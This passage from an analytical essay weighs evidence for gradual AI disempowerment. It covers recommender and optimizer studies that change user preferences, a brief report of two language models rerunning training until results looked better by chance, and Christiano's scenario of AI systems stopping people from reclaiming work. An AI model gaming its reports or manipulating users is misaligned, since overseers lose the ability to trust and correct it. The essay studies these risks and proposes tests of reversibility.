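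The upper optimizer was population-based training, which trains several copies of a learner at once. At intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts their settings. In one test, each learner repeatedly chose to defect or cooperate, and its reward also depended on its previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
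|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round, so a short-sighted learner should always defect, which earns −0.5 a round. Always cooperating earns 0. Cooperation counts as a failure in this test because the learner is giving up reward now to improve its own future situation. With the standard training method, short-sighted learners almost never failed. Adding population-based training with a large population made them fail often, because this upper optimizer kept copying learners that happened to cooperate and so scored higher. Even without population-based training, short-sighted training wasn't a complete safeguard, since Q-learning, another common method, failed in three of five runs.

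Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers came back more often if they liked what they saw. Adding the upper optimizer made predictions accurate sooner but also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that stronger systems are more likely to exploit the incentive.

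The team built the simulation so that recommendations would change readers, which means it can't show how much they change real people. The team also tried moving each learner between separate copies of its environment, so that the learner wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

The language models at YouTube have a role similar to that of Krueger and colleagues' upper optimizer, so they could, without planning to, select a ranking model that changes viewers. This is an inference, because that optimizer was a simple selection rule, not a language model.

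### What happens when the recommender plans ahead

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested recommenders that directly optimize for long-term engagement. They simulated users whose tastes could drift toward whatever the users expected the recommender to offer. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so the recommender could get more engagement by moving people toward those tastes.

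The team gave the items users chose three separate scores, based on the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
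| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but its items scored slightly below zero when judged by users' starting tastes. The penalized version did much better in the last two columns, as expected, because the team trained it to raise all three scores. It got 30% less engagement than the unpenalized long-term version, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight. A company that earns money from engagement would have a strong reason not to use the penalized version.

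A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so the team also trained a model to infer them from past choices. When they used this model to train and judge a long-term recommender without the penalty, it estimated the recommender's total score at 7.17, more than twice the true score of 3.36. It still ranked the penalized version higher, so even an inaccurate monitor could have identified the safer system. But Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions that would reward manipulation, and they don't claim that real users would respond the same way.

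### Evidence from real users

A sleep campaign on a large Chinese short-video platform shows how an instruction to a learning system can have the opposite of its intended effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies the campaign's short videos, in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, the platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

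Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been underestimating some users' interest in celebrities. Those users' reactions to the sleep videos gave it new data, and it began recommending more celebrity content. The effect is surprisingly large, given that the platform stopped boosting the videos for each user after showing one. People gave the order, but a language model agent told to reduce late-night use could cause the same reversal. If this explanation is right, the recommender detected an existing interest rather than creating one, so the experiment doesn't confirm the mechanism in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

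*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Among those who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on these views.

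The accounts people followed may explain this difference. The algorithm led new users to follow more conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the accounts they had found through it. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt toward the other side. The users who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the team couldn't measure.

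Gauthier and colleagues show that a recommender can change people's political views, and that the change lasts after the recommender is turned off. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but their results don't show that the change in views contributed to that increase. So far, only simulations have shown a recommender changing people's tastes because doing so raises its score.

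Better evidence will be hard to get. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out that experiments on real platforms are short and subject to the platforms' policies, while simulations can cover long periods but depend on their assumptions.

### How well the premises hold up

Companies have handed many decisions to systems that optimize proxies, including which ads and videos billions of people see. The wider economy had changed much less when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, and it still depended on people. They reported that American workers had received about 60% of national income for over a century, and that consumer spending was fairly stable at around 70%.

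Optimizers have also started to supervise other optimizers, as language models do at YouTube and Meta. People still choose the top-level metrics and can stop both systems, though Meta's researchers plan to automate some of this supervision.

There is plenty of evidence that favorable reports can hide bad results. Attribution reports credit ads with sales that would have happened anyway, and two language models repeated training runs until one run looked better by chance. But researchers found these errors by comparing the reports with other evidence, such as a control group or a full record of the runs. A misleading report does much less damage while someone can still make that comparison.

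The claim that people will lose the ability to notice or reverse the drift has the weakest support today. Auditors detected skewed ad delivery with $20 campaigns, and a company can still switch off its agent and run its ads by hand. Christiano said in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that this could change if people delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. They would have no other workforce to fall back on, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them from trying to take the work back. The advertising and recommender cases don't involve anything close to that level of dependence or AI power.

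### Objections and answers

Platforms test changes on live users before launch. This is a good defense against harms that lower the metric during the test, such as a proxy that drives people away, but it doesn't work when changing users' preferences raises the metric. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the long-term recommender would have won an A/B test on engagement by 31%. Asking users whether they were satisfied might not help either, because they would answer according to their new tastes. The platform would have to compare the recommendations with preferences it had recorded earlier.

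Companies also lose money from bad proxies, so they have a reason to replace them. YouTube accepted a 20% fall in views when it stopped optimizing for clicks. But this incentive is much weaker when the proxy benefits the company but harms someone else. Christiano treats profit itself as a proxy for value to customers. In his account, companies could eventually raise profit through manipulation or by influencing their regulators.

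Laws and audits have forced changes too, such as Meta's correction of how it delivered American housing ads, but that correction started more than three years after researchers published evidence that delivery was skewed. Critch would add that countries compete for business by loosening their rules, but acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised standards.

A further objection is that each change has only a small effect. The new reward at YouTube raised the site-wide metric by just 0.05%. Suppose each launch also changed something that nobody measures, such as how well informed viewers are, by 0.05%. The total would depend on whether the changes pointed in the same direction:

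| Launches | Total decline if every change is harmful | Typical total change if directions are random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 1.6% |

Small effects are therefore reassuring only if they tend to cancel out. They may not, because a company that selects every launch on the same metric is likely to repeat the same mistake. A large total is much easier to detect, though someone would still have to decide to measure it. If a platform kept some users on the original system for 100 launches, finding a 4.9% gap would take about one ten-thousandth as much data as finding a 0.05% gap.

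Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. People interpret what happens to them, organize and resist, and this has shaped how societies used earlier technologies. The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance but argue that one defense can weaken another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would come to depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Jedlička doesn't predict a smooth outcome either, and warns that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict.

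### Documented harms and the forecast

The documented harms are limited. Job ads have reached skewed audiences, feeds have shown people political posts they said they didn't want, and X's algorithm has shifted some users' views. People designed and supervised most of the systems involved, and they kept the power to intervene in every case.

The catastrophe is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues cite Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is a personal judgment, not a calculation from data. There is little historical evidence to draw on, because no society has ever been able to do without its people's work.

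Measurements could show whether the forecast is becoming more likely to come true. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking how complex laws become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

Companies that use directing agents could also test directly whether they can still reverse course. Once a year, a company could switch off its agent for a month in part of its business and record how long people take to do the agent's job well. A recommender's operator could restore an old configuration for a random group of users and check whether their behavior reverts. If either test gave worse results each year, that would support the premise that currently has the least evidence.
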